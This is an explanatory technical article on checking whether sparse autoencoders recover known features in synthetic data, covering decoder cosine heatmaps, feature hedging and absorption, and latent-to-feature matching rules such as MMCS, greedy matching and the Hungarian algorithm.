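# Measuring whether a sparse autoencoder has recovered known features: decoder cosine similarity, matching and their pitfalls

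## Sparse autoencoders and tests with known features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one to break that activity into parts a person can interpret. Each layer of a language model turns the text it is processing into a list of numbers, called an activation. The SAE rewrites every activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that each direction stands for something the language model represents, such as French text or a mention of a dog. Nobody has a list of what a language model represents to check the dictionary against, so researchers test SAEs on artificial data. They choose the directions, build activations from them, train an SAE on those activations and look for the original directions in its dictionary. They usually measure the match by cosine similarity, the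 cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

### Features in superposition

SAEs rest on an assumption about how networks store information, the linear representation hypothesis. It holds that each property a network tracks, called a feature, has its own direction in the space of activations, and that an activation is roughly the sum of the directions of the features present:

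x ≈ a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + a_N f_N

Here x is an activation of n numbers, fᵢ is the direction of feature i, with length 1, and aᵢ is the strength of that feature on this input. "Sparse" means that most of the aᵢ are zero on most inputs. For example, a paragraph about French contract law is rarely also about chess or DNA.

A space of n dimensions has at most n mutually perpendicular directions. A network that represents more than n features in that space must let some of their directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. They proposed it to explain why single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. Such neurons are weaker evidence of superposition than they seem, because perpendicular features also produce them. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that this happens when the features are rotated away from the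 neurons' axes.

Their smallest example shows why sparse features can share dimensions. Two features share one dimension, with directions +1 and −1, and each is present independently with probability p and strength 1. A positive number is read as feature 1 and a negative number as feature 2. This readout fails only when both features are present and cancel to zero, which happens with probability p². At p = 0.05, that is one input in 400, and the readout explains 1 − p/(1 − p), or about 95%, of each feature's variance. The best linear readout explains at most 50%, however rare the features are. Recovering features from superposition therefore requires a nonlinear step, which the SAE has.

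### The autoencoder

An SAE has a single hidden layer. Its hidden units are called latents, and there are usually many more of them than there are dimensions in x. Latent j has an encoder direction eⱼ and a bias bⱼ, which together determine when it fires, and a decoder direction dⱼ, which it adds to the output. Apart from notation, the equations are those in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, a benchmark built on synthetic data:

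zⱼ = σ(eⱼ · (x − c) + bⱼ)

x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_M d_M + c

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(z)

M is the number of latents and c is an offset that all inputs share. The function σ sets weak responses to zero; the simplest choice, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. The loss is the squared reconstruction error plus λ times a penalty S on activity. Many recipes add a further term that revives latents that have stopped firing. The loss doesn't refer to the true directions, so an SAE finds them only if the sparse description of the data with the lowest loss happens to be the true one.

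The main variants differ in how they enforce sparsity or arrange the dictionary:

- L1 SAEs use ReLU and take the sum of all latent activations as the penalty. This also shrinks the activations: a latent that has to output 2 under the loss (2 − z)² + z does best at z = 1.5.
- TopK SAEs drop the penalty, keep the k largest latents on each input and set the rest to zero.
- BatchTopK SAEs apply that rule to a whole batch of inputs, so that k holds on average and a busy input can use more latents than a quiet one.
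- JumpReLU SAEs give each latent its own learned threshold, below which it outputs zero, and penalise the number of active latents.
- Matryoshka SAEs train nested groups of latents, each of which must reconstruct the input alone, and this pushes common, general features into the smallest group.

An SAE's L0 is the average number of latents active on one input. The data also have an L0, which is the average number of true features active at once.

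### An answer key by construction

The fᵢ of a real language model are unknown, so evaluations have to use substitutes. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, compare SAEs with dictionaries computed from concepts that matter for a specific task, so they test only for concepts that someone thought to include. Other evaluations use proxies, such as how well a short description predicts when a latent fires. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested these proxies on SAEs in which one part stayed at or close to its random starting values during training. These SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones, and 0.73 for targeted edits to the model's behaviour, compared with 0.72. Since nearly random directions can reach such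 scores, the scores do not show that an SAE has found the right directions.

Synthetic data supply the missing key. The recipe is short:

1. Draw N random vectors and divide each by its length. These are the true features, and they stay fixed for the whole experiment.
2. For each sample, draw which features fire, feature i with probability pᵢ.
3. Draw a magnitude for every feature that fires.
4. Multiply each direction by its magnitude and add up the results, with a constant offset if desired.

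The SAE trains on the sums alone, and the experimenter keeps everything else.

One sample can be worked by hand. Take four features in three dimensions: f₁ = (1, 0, 0), f₂ = (0, 1, 0), f₃ = (0, 0, 1) and f₄ = (0.6, 0, 0.8). Suppose features 2 and 4 fire, with magnitudes 1 and 2. The activation is

x = 1·(0, 1, 0) + 2·(0.6, 0, 0.8) = (1.2, 1, 1.6)

The combination 1.2f₁ + 1f₂ + 1.6f₃ gives exactly the same vector, so reconstruction error cannot distinguish the true decomposition from this false one. Sparsity can, because the true decomposition uses two features with magnitudes that sum to 3, while the false one uses three with magnitudes that sum to 3.8. The L1 penalty is therefore lower for the true decomposition, and a TopK SAE with k = 2 cannot produce the false one.

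Encoding is harder than decoding, because the encoder must recover the magnitudes from x in one step. The dot products of x with the four directions are 1.2, 1, 1.6 and 2. Those for features 1 and 3 are positive even though neither feature is present, because f₄ overlaps with both directions. Biases of −1.2 and −1.6 would bring these two activations to zero, but the latent for feature 1 would then also stay at zero whenever feature 1 was present alone with magnitude 1. An encoder direction of (1, 0, −0.75) works better for feature 1, because its dot product is 1 with f₁ and 0 with f₄. A good latent can therefore need an encoder direction that differs from its decoder direction. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) ties the two directions for conceptual clarity, even though this may worsen reconstruction.

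### What counts as recovery

Latents have no natural order because training starts from random weights. The latent for feature 4 may be in position 17, so the experimenter has to compare every latent with every feature before matching them.

The length of dⱼ is also arbitrary, though it doesn't affect cosine similarity. Doubling dⱼ and halving eⱼ and bⱼ halves latent j's activation but leaves a ReLU SAE's reconstruction unchanged. Under an L1 penalty this rescaling lowers the loss, so training could keep lowering it this way without learning anything. The usual remedy is to hold every decoder direction at length 1. *PhysSAE* (2026), which applies SAEs to networks trained on physics problems, does so after each training step, on the ground that scale would otherwise spread arbitrarily over the encoder, decoder and activations.

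Shi and colleagues define identification as recovery of the directions "up to permutation, sign, and scale". But sign matters in an SAE with non-negative activations, because each latent can only add positive multiples of its decoder direction dⱼ. If dⱼ points opposite to its feature, the latent pushes the reconstruction in the wrong direction every time it fires.

The data can also leave the true features ambiguous. Suppose features 1 and 2 in the example always fire together, with equal magnitude, so that every sample contains some multiple of (1, 1, 0). An SAE that learns one latent along (0.71, 0.71, 0) has a cosine of 0.71 with each feature and fails the test, even though it has described the data as well as possible. A reader of *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* objected that the experimenter had chosen the basis arbitrarily and that the samples given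 to the SAE held no information about the choice. A fair test needs features that fire separately often enough to be distinguishable in the data.

"The SAE recovered the features" can mean that some decoder direction points along each true feature, that each latent fires exactly when its feature is present, or that x̂ is close to x, which researchers usually report as variance explained. An SAE can easily meet one of these criteria and fail another. In the four-feature example, an SAE with just three latents, along f₁, f₂ and f₃, can reconstruct every sample perfectly, yet it has no latent for feature 4, and the nearest one has a cosine of 0.8. Korznikov and colleagues found the same problem at a larger scale, where a BatchTopK SAE explained about 67% of the variance but only 3 of 3,200 true features had a latent with a cosine above 0.8.

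A latent can also have the right direction but fire on the wrong inputs, because the decoder sets its direction and the encoder determines when it fires. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) examined features that had passed a cosine similarity threshold of 0.90. For 9% of them in a well-trained SAE, and up to 77% in a degraded one, the matching latent never fired when the feature was present. The 9% matters more, because few people would rely on the degraded SAE. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso let feature magnitudes vary more widely in their data, decoder directions improved but firing accuracy fell for every SAE they trained. Their explanation is that strong firings make a direction easier to identify, while weak ones are hard to distinguish from the overlap of other features.

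### Where the test came from

The underlying problem is older than SAEs. Sparse coding, which Olshausen and Field introduced in 1996, represents each signal as a sum of a few elements from a learned dictionary, and later theorists worked out when that dictionary can be recovered. Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, then at the AI safety company Conjecture, took up the question for neural network activations in December 2022, in *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. Beforehand, they doubted that a method as simple as a one-layer autoencoder with an L1 penalty would find the true features, and thought it might reconstruct its inputs well with the wrong ones.

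Their data had 512 features, drawn uniformly from the sphere in 256 dimensions. On average 5 fired at a time, some far more often than others, with magnitudes uniform between 0 and 1. To score the result they introduced mean maximum cosine similarity (MMCS) to this field:

MMCS = (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(dⱼ, fᵢ)

The score is the average, over all true features, of each feature's cosine similarity with the decoder direction of its nearest latent. Several features can match the same latent, and duplicate latents don't lower the score. The paper acknowledges this limitation.

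The autoencoder recovered the features when the penalty coefficient was between about 0.03 and 0.3, and recovery stayed nearly complete with dictionaries up to eight times larger than the number of features. These coefficients need converting before reuse, because the authors divided the reconstruction error by the number of dimensions and the penalty by the number of latents. For 512 latents, their range corresponds to λ between 0.015 and 0.15 in the loss given above. Sharkey later called the division by the number of latents "pretty silly". That division probably explains part of why larger dictionaries needed larger coefficients in the Conjecture report. With eight times as many latents, the coefficient has to be eight times larger to keep λ the same.

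On a small language model, the same method gave much less clear results, which Sharkey attributed largely to undertraining. In June 2023, *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* reproduced the toy result with open code (the original code was proprietary) and mentioned further replications by Trenton Bricken at Anthropic and by Adam Shai. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024), which Sharkey co-authored, applied the method more fully to language models.

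Readers on the forum LessWrong questioned the toy data early. Two features per dimension is only mild superposition, which the authors had listed among the likely reasons why their toy data and the language model behaved differently. Nothing suggests that real features all have the same typical magnitude. One reader noticed, and the authors agreed, that the supposedly correlated features had only correlated firing probabilities. Once those probabilities were fixed, knowing that one feature had fired gave no information about another. An Anthropic researcher described an alternative measure, the length of the difference between latent and feature, which can handle features of unequal length but lacks a natural scale from 0 to 1. For vectors of length 1, both measures give the same ranking because ‖d − f‖² = 2 − 2cos(d, f), so a cosine of 0.9 corresponds to a distance of about 0.45.

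### What makes a test easy or hard

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe synthetic data as a lower-bound test. An SAE that fails when every feature is a straight direction by construction is unlikely to work on a language model, where features may not be straight directions. Success on synthetic data is weaker evidence about how an SAE will do on a language model, and its strength depends on choices the experimenter made before training. The three generators described so far differ in nearly all of these choices.

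| | Conjecture | Korznikov and colleagues | Chanin and Garriga-Alonso |
|---|---|---|---|
| True features | 512 | 3,200 | 16,384 |
| Dimensions | 256 | 100 | 768 |
| Features per dimension | 2 | 32 | 21 |
| True L0 | 5 | 20 | 34 |
| Rough interference, √(L0/n) | 0.14 | 0.45 | 0.21 |
| Firing frequencies | decaying | equal, or heavy-tailed | heavy-tailed |
| Correlated firing | no | no | yes |
| Parent-child hierarchy | no | no | yes |
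| SAE latents | 512, then varied | 3,200 | 4,096 |
| SAE L0 | set through the penalty | 20 | 15 to 45 |

Authors quote the number of features per dimension more than any other figure. Korznikov and colleagues criticise earlier tests for staying near 2, when SAEs on language models commonly have 32 or more latents per dimension. But this ratio is an incomplete guide to a test's difficulty. Two random directions in n dimensions have a typical cosine of about 1/√n. If L0 features are present, each with magnitude 1, a readout along the direction of an absent feature therefore picks up roughly √(L0/n) from them. By this crude measure, the 100-dimensional test is about twice as noisy as the one with 16,384 features.

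Noise of that kind does not by itself prevent an SAE from recovering features. When Korznikov and colleagues gave all features the same firing frequency, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. Recovery fell to 43% when they spread the frequencies from about 6 in 100 down to 3 in a million, keeping the dimensions, the number of features and the true L0 unchanged. The features the SAE found were mostly the frequent ones. The rarest features fire about once in 300,000 samples and contribute almost nothing to the reconstruction error, so training puts little pressure on the SAE to assign latents to them.

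To generate correlated features, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso draw one Gaussian number per feature for each sample, with correlations between the numbers. Feature i fires if its number exceeds the cutoff that a standard Gaussian exceeds with probability pᵢ (1.645 for a feature that fires 5% of the time). This keeps each feature at its target frequency while related features fire together. As they strengthened the correlations, variance explained rose and firing accuracy declined. These results fit earlier findings that SAEs mix correlated features into one latent, a failure called feature hedging.

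Hierarchy is a stricter form of dependence, in which "golden retriever" fires only if "dog" does. The generator sets a child feature's magnitude to zero whenever its parent is absent, so it has to raise the child's initial firing probability to compensate. A child meant to fire on 5% of samples, under a parent that fires on 20%, needs an initial probability of 25%. The generator can also allow at most one child of the same parent to fire on each sample, so that an animal is never both a dog and a bird. Hierarchical data makes feature absorption more likely, in which the latent for a general feature stops firing when a more specific latent supplies that feature's direction instead.

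Tests also differ in the width of the SAE. Korznikov and colleagues gave theirs exactly as many latents as there were features, so a shortage of latents cannot explain any failure in their results. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso deliberately used a quarter as many latents as features, because they hold that SAEs on language models are always too narrow. With one latent per feature, such an SAE can recover at most 25% of the features, and it can lower its squared error by blending several into one latent. They regard that blending as the problem to solve, not as a flaw in the test. Their position is reasonable for comparing architectures under realistic conditions, but a low score at that width cannot show whether the method would have found the features with enough latents.

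L0 raises a similar issue. On data with 34 active features, an SAE limited to 15 active latents must merge or drop some features, and one allowed 45 has spare latents to fill. Matching the true L0 may not fully solve this. Shi and colleagues cite work by Chanin in which the L0 that gave the best decoder directions was not the one that gave the most accurate firing.

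## Reading the decoder-feature cosine heatmap

The heatmap has one row per latent and one column per true feature, and colours each cell by the cosine between the latent's trained decoder direction and the feature. It shows which features the SAE missed and where their directions ended up, which an average such as MMCS cannot show. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) similarly argues that when two SAEs are compared, a single score gives the size of a disagreement but not its location.

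### Drawing the grid

1. Divide every decoder direction and every true feature by its length. Stack them as the rows of two matrices, D and F.
2. Multiply them: C = D Fᵀ. The entry in row j and column i is cos(dⱼ, fᵢ).
3. Order the columns by something in the data, such as firing frequency, with each parent feature next to its children. Then order the rows so that each feature's best latent sits on the diagonal. Put leftover latents at the bottom instead of dropping them.
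4. Choose a colour scale that is white at 0, with one colour for positive values and another for negative ones. Fix its limits at −1 and 1 in every panel.
5. Draw two more grids beside the first: the encoder directions' cosines with the features, with rows in the same order, and the features' cosines with one another, F Fᵀ.

Plotting absolute values would hide the sign, which is the main clue to some failures. If the features are perpendicular and there is one latent for each, perfect recovery gives one bright cell (cosine 1) in every row and column and white cells (cosine 0) everywhere else.

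The grid below is an invented example with six latents and four perpendicular features. It contains most of the patterns that appear in real experiments.

| Latent | f₀ | f₁ | f₂ | f₃ | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | clean match for f₀ |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 | 0 | f₁ with f₀ mixed in |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | match for f₂ |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | second latent on f₂ |
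| 5 | −0.29 | 0 | 0 | 0.96 | f₃ with a negative part of f₀ |
| 6 | 0.08 | −0.11 | 0.05 | −0.02 | dead or unrelated |

### Too many latents

*Broken Latents*, a post on toy models, describes an SAE with eight latents and four perpendicular features in 20 dimensions, so four of the heatmap's rows are spare. Each feature is present independently in 20% of samples. Ideally four latents would match the features and four would die, but only two died. Another duplicated a latent that already matched a feature, and the last pointed along the sum of features 0 and 1, with a cosine of about 0.71 to each. Both features also kept their own clean rows. The combined latent lowers the L1 penalty when both features are present, because it can output 1.41 where two separate latents would output 1 each. When the encoder and decoder directions were tied, the same data gave four clean rows and four dead latents.

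A dead latent's row is rarely pure white. If its direction is still close to random, its cosines typically have a magnitude of about 1/√n in n dimensions, or 0.22 when n is 20, so faint cells in a small toy model can be noise. A dead latent can also have a bright row, so identifying dead latents requires counting how often each one fires.

### Too few latents: hedging

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, trained SAEs with a single latent on two perpendicular features. Feature 1 fired on 25% of samples. When feature 2 fired independently on 20% of samples, the latent matched feature 1 and ignored feature 2, and the decoder's offset absorbed feature 2's average contribution. In a second setup, feature 2 fired only alongside feature 1, in a fifth of the samples where feature 1 fired, and the latent's row showed both features. Its cosine with feature 2 was about a quarter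 of its cosine with feature 1 in both the encoder and the decoder.

That quarter comes from minimizing the reconstruction error. With one latent and an offset, every reconstruction lies on a line, and the squared error is lowest when the line runs in the direction in which the data vary most. The two features' firings have variances of 0.1875 and 0.0475 and a covariance of 0.0375, so the best direction is f₁ + 0.25f₂. The expected squared error is 0.038 for this mixture and 0.048 for a latent along f₁ alone, so training moves the latent toward the mixture.

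The covariance also sets the sign of the mixed-in component. When Chanin and colleagues made feature 2 fire 10% of the time with feature 1 and 20% of the time without it, the latent acquired a negative component of feature 2. A stronger L1 penalty didn't remove it, because a negative component never makes the latent fire more often. When the features were positively correlated and feature 2 could also fire alone, mixing did cause extra firings, and raising the L1 coefficient from 0.001 to 0.1 gave a clean row. Adding a second latent gave two clean rows at the lower coefficient, whether the correlation was positive or negative.

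### Absorption and splitting

Hierarchical features can make a latent mix features in the heatmap even when there are enough latents. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) trained four latents on four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions. Feature 0 fired on 25% of samples and each of the others on 5%. When the features fired independently, the heatmap was clean, with each latent matching one feature. They then let feature 1 fire only when feature 0 did. The decoder row for feature 0 stayed clean, but the row for feature 1 now contained both features in equal parts. In the encoder heatmap, the row for feature 0 had a negative cell at feature 1, so the latent for feature 0 switched off whenever feature 1 was present.

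Their proof explains why training favours this arrangement. Let δ measure the degree of absorption, from 0 to 1:

parent latent: encoder f₀ − δf₁, decoder f₀

child latent: encoder f₁, decoder f₁ + δf₀

When both features are present with strength 1, the parent latent outputs 1 − δ and the child latent outputs 1. The reconstruction is (1 − δ)f₀ + f₁ + δf₀ = f₀ + f₁, which is exact for every δ. Total activation is 2 − δ, so an L1 penalty pushes δ towards 1. If decoder directions must have length 1, the total falls from 2 at δ = 0 to 1.41 at δ = 1, close to the activation of 1.42 reported in *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs*, an earlier post on the same experiment. Chanin and colleagues found the same pattern without an L1 penalty in a BatchTopK SAE, where absorption frees a place among the latents allowed to fire.

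Absorption can also be partial. In one run in the post, feature 1 fired without its parent 5% of the time. The child latent output 0.93 when feature 1 was alone. When both features were present, it output 1.07 and the parent latent output 0.61. These activations imply that the child latent's decoder direction has a cosine of about 0.93 with the child feature and 0.36 with the parent feature. With a penalty four times as strong, the activations imply a cosine of 0.71 with both, which is full absorption.

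In feature splitting, a general latent in a narrow SAE gives way to several specific ones in a wider SAE. Chanin and colleagues found one latent for tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another for those starting with a capital "L". If a heatmap had a single column for "starts with L", both rows would be bright there. With separate columns for the specific features the picture is more complicated, as an example in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) illustrates. Every input is a cat or a dog, and both are pets, so each activation is pet + cat or pet + dog. The heatmap then depends on the number of latents:

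| Latents in the SAE | Row | pet | cat | dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.71 | 0 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With two latents, the pet column is a stripe through both rows. No latent represents pets in general, even though the reconstruction is perfect.

Hedging and absorption can both put two features in one decoder row, so you need the encoder grid to tell them apart. Hedging mixes the features in roughly the same way in the encoder and the decoder. Absorption leaves the parent's decoder row clean and puts a negative cell in its encoder row. This test is less reliable in superposition, where a good encoder also has negative cells. In the four-feature example above, the encoder direction (1, 0, −0.75) works well for feature 1, but its cosine with feature 3 is −0.6.

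### Too few latents firing: the five-feature experiment

An SAE with enough latents can still hedge if too few of them are allowed to fire at once. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) demonstrated this by training BatchTopK SAEs, which allow a fractional L0, on five perpendicular features in 20 dimensions. Each feature fired with probability 0.4, so the true L0 was 2. Feature 0 was positively correlated with each of the other four, which were uncorrelated with one another.

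At an L0 of 2, the heatmap was clean. At 1.8, the rows for features 1 to 4 each had a positive cell at feature 0 and no component of one another, which formed a stripe down feature 0's column. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then reversed the correlations, so that feature 0 tended to be absent when the others fired. The heatmap was still clean at an L0 of 2, but the stripe at 1.8 was now negative. Because only the correlations had changed, this is good evidence that they determine the sign of the mixing.

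Absorption adds a positive component of the parent feature to the child's decoder row, so it could explain the positive stripe, with feature 0 as the parent of the other four, but not the negative one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso interpret both stripes as hedging.

The run at an L0 of 1.8 started from the true solution, with encoder and decoder directions equal to the features and all biases at zero, and training moved away from it. The true features are therefore not a stable solution at that L0, and neither a better initialization nor longer training would fix the mixing. If the run had started from a random initialization, the mixed heatmap might only have meant that training got stuck before it reached the true solution.

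The run doesn't show where an SAE with random starting weights would end up. If there are several mixed solutions, training that starts from the true features may settle in the nearest one. The run also doesn't test how easily training finds the features, because the diagonal in the heatmap was there from the start and only the departures from it result from training. Mixed solutions can also persist after L0 is corrected. In a larger model with 50 features in the same paper, SAEs that began with too low an L0 did not fully recover after it rose to the true value.

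### A mixed latent that passes the threshold

A row can be visibly mixed and still count as a match. Suppose a latent points along f₁ + 0.3f₀, where the two features are perpendicular and have length 1. The latent's length is √(1 + 0.09) = 1.044, so

cosine with f₁ = 1/1.044 = 0.96

cosine with f₀ = 0.3/1.044 = 0.29

It passes a recovery threshold of 0.95, the strictest in the published range, although the cell for f₀ is clearly coloured. A latent can pass a threshold t while containing a second feature with up to √(1/t² − 1) times the weight of the first. This limit is 0.33 at a threshold of 0.95, 0.48 at 0.9 and 0.75 at 0.8. The hedged latent f₁ + 0.25f₂ from the single-latent experiment would pass at 0.95, and the partially absorbed latent, which has a cosine of 0.93, would pass at 0.9.

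The off-diagonal cell is much more sensitive to contamination than the matched cosine. If a decoder direction picks up a small component of size a from another feature, its cosine with that feature rises by about a, while the matched cosine falls by only about a²/2.

### How the picture can mislead

**Sorting creates a diagonal.** Step 3 puts the largest cosines on the diagonal, so a bright diagonal tends to appear whatever the SAE has learned. With 3,200 random latents and 3,200 random features in 100 dimensions, the size that Korznikov and colleagues used, a typical cosine is 0.1. Each latent's best match has a cosine of about 0.35, however, and sorting places many of these matches on the diagonal. If the plotting software scales its colours to the largest value in the grid, the result can look like recovery. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reorder the latents in all their heatmaps and note that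 this loses no generality. Reordering doesn't change the SAE, but a reader still needs to know how bright a diagonal chance would produce.

The simplest check is to run SAEs with known faults through the same plotting code. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses three kinds of control: SAEs with random weights, a trained SAE with its decoder rows shuffled, and a perfect SAE built from the true features. Sorting undoes the shuffle, so the shuffled SAE's decoder heatmap looks exactly like the original's, even though its latents now add one another's directions. The fault is visible only in an encoder heatmap that keeps the decoder's row order.

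**Overlapping features colour the background.** A perfect SAE reproduces the features' cosine matrix, F Fᵀ, which is white off the diagonal only if the features are perpendicular. In the four-feature example, a perfect latent for feature 4 has cosines of 0.6 with feature 1 and 0.8 with feature 3. Some colour remains even when features are arranged to be as nearly perpendicular as possible. The ten features in nine dimensions in *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* have cosines of about ±0.1 with each other. Plotting F Fᵀ alongside the heatmap shows how much colour to expect. If each feature has one matched latent, subtracting F Fᵀ from the sorted heatmap leaves only the errors.

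The cosines between latents can't replace the heatmap, because latents can mix features and still be perpendicular to one another. *Broken Latents* includes an example of this in a tied SAE with five latents for 20 features. Feature 12 fired whenever feature 5 or feature 7 did, and the latents for features 5 and 7 each had a positive component of feature 12 and a negative component of the other's feature. All five latents were still perpendicular to one another. This is possible because the directions f₅ + af₁₂ − bf₇ and f₇ + af₁₂ − bf₅ have a dot product of a² − 2b, which is zero when b = a²/2. According to the post, the negative components compensate for samples in which both latents fire and would otherwise add too much of feature 12, so they are not a result of anti-correlation.

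**Wide colour limits can hide faint mixing.** A latent with a cosine of 0.95 to its feature has 1 − 0.95², or about 10%, of its squared length outside that feature's direction. If this remainder is spread evenly over 49 other features, all perpendicular to each other and to the first, the latent has a cosine of about 0.045 with each. Those cells look almost white on a scale from −1 to 1, but a second panel with limits of ±0.2 makes them visible.

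A faint cell can still indicate absorption. In an SAE trained on Google's language model Gemma 2, Chanin and colleagues found that the latent for the word "short" had absorbed the feature "starts with S", even though its cosine with that feature's direction was only 0.12. The main "starts with S" latent had about five times the cosine, but the "short" latent fired about five times as strongly, so both contributed a similar amount along that direction. The same can happen on synthetic data when features have unequal magnitudes. If a child feature always fires at five times its parent's strength, full absorption gives a latent along f₀ + 5f₁, with a cosine of 0.98 with the child and only 0.20 with the parent. Absorption may therefore be less visible elsewhere than in toy models where every feature has strength 1.

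**Large grids are unreadable.** Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark has 4,096 latents and 16,384 features, so its full heatmap has 67 million cells, about eight for every pixel of a 4K screen. The plotting software must average or skip cells, and either can erase a diagonal one cell wide. A random sample of rows or a sample of the worst matches is readable. Plotting only the 50 best-matched rows would make almost any SAE look good.

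**A heatmap shows one run on one dataset, and whoever published it chose the run.** A clean result may depend on the data as much as on the method. *Feature Hedging* gives an example with a Matryoshka SAE whose inner group contained a single latent. Hedging added positive parts of three child features to the parent's encoder row, and absorption added negative parts. When all three children were equally likely, weighting the inner group's loss by 0.25 made the two errors nearly cancel, and the heatmap was almost perfect. When the children fired on 2%, 20% and 50% of the parent's appearances, no single weight worked for all three. The best weight left the most frequent child slightly hedged and the rarest slightly absorbed.

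## Matching latents to features

A heatmap shows which latents lie near which features, but computing a score from it requires a rule for choosing which cells to average. Researchers use several rules, which can give the same SAE very different scores. The grid below shows the differences using two perpendicular features and two latents.

| Latent | f₁ | f₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.05 |

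Latent 1 mixes both features. Latent 2 is a poor copy of f₁, with about half of its squared length outside the span of the two features. Neither latent cleanly represents one feature, so there is no correct pairing. f₁ has two mediocre candidates and f₂ has only one, and the matching rules differ in how they handle this.

### The procedures, step by step

MMCS averages the largest cosine in each feature's column. Both columns peak at latent 1, with 0.75 and 0.65, so the score is 0.70 and latent 1 counts twice. Finding the maxima takes one pass over the M × N cells, which can be computed in blocks to avoid holding the whole grid in memory.

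The same search along the rows finds the nearest feature for each latent. Both latents are nearest to f₁, with cosine similarities of 0.75 and 0.70. The average is 0.725, which includes no similarity to f₂.

The remaining procedures are one-to-one, so no latent or feature can appear in two pairs. Best-pair greedy matching has four steps:

1. Sort all the cells from the highest cosine to the lowest.
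2. Pair the latent and the feature of the top cell.
3. Cross out the rest of that row and that column.
4. Go to the highest cell that is left, and repeat until the latents or the features run out.

Here it pairs latent 1 with f₁ at a cosine of 0.75. That leaves latent 2 and f₂, whose cosine is 0.05, so the average is 0.40.

Index-order greedy matching skips the sort. It goes through the latents in the order the SAE stores them and gives each its best remaining feature. It is easy to implement by accident, as a loop over latents that keeps a list of used features. If latent 1 comes first, the average is again 0.40. If latent 2 comes first, it takes f₁ at 0.70, latent 1 gets f₂ at 0.65, and the average is 0.675. The order of the latents is arbitrary, so part of this score is noise unrelated to what the SAE learned. A loop over features has the same flaw.

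Optimal matching looks for the one-to-one pairing with the highest total. Trying every pairing is hopeless beyond a dozen or so latents, but the Hungarian algorithm finds the best one efficiently. It gives each latent j a number uⱼ and each feature i a number vᵢ, chosen so that uⱼ + vᵢ is never below the cosine in their cell. The sum of all these numbers is then an upper limit on the total of any pairing, and the algorithm lowers the limit until some pairing reaches it:

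1. Start with each latent's highest cosine, u₁ = 0.75 and u₂ = 0.70, and with v₁ = v₂ = 0. The limit is 1.45. A pairing can reach it only through cells where uⱼ + vᵢ equals the cosine, and so far both of those cells are in the column of f₁.
2. Lower u₁ and u₂ by 0.10 and raise v₁ by 0.10. The limit falls to 1.35, and the cell for latent 1 and f₂ now fits exactly as well.
3. Pair latent 2 with f₁ and latent 1 with f₂. Their total is 0.70 + 0.65 = 1.35, which equals the limit, so no other pairing can beat it.

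The average is 0.675. Moving latent 1 from f₁ to f₂ loses 0.10, whereas moving latent 2 would lose 0.65. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) run the algorithm with SciPy's `linear_sum_assignment`, which minimises the total unless the caller sets `maximize=True`. Without that setting, it returns the worst pairing instead of the best, which in this example averages 0.40 and looks like an ordinary result for a poor SAE.

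Exact bipartite matching above a threshold finds how many features can each have their own latent with a cosine of at least t. It links every latent and feature whose cosine meets the threshold, then finds the largest set of links in which no latent or feature appears twice. At t = 0.60, f₁ is linked to both latents and f₂ only to latent 1. If the search first pairs f₁ with latent 1, f₂ has no latent left, so the search moves f₁ to latent 2 and pairs f₂ with latent 1. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, used this method with a threshold of 0.95 and tested the code on grids designed to make greedy matching fail.

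| Procedure | Pairs in the example | Average | Count at 0.72 | Count at 0.60 | Steps, for M ≤ N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest latent for each feature (MMCS) | f₁–1, f₂–1 | 0.70 | 1 | 2 | MN |
| Nearest feature for each latent | 1–f₁, 2–f₁ | 0.725 | 1 | 2 | MN |
| Best-pair greedy | 1–f₁, 2–f₂ | 0.40 | 1 | 1 | MN log₂(MN) |
| Index-order greedy, latent 1 first | 1–f₁, 2–f₂ | 0.40 | 1 | 1 | MN |
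| Index-order greedy, latent 2 first | 2–f₁, 1–f₂ | 0.675 | 0 | 2 | MN |
| Optimal | 2–f₁, 1–f₂ | 0.675 | 0 | 2 | M²N at worst |
| Exact matching above a threshold t | depends on t | none | 1 | 2 | E√(M + N), with E cells above t |

The count for the nearest-feature rule is a number of latents; the other counts are numbers of features.

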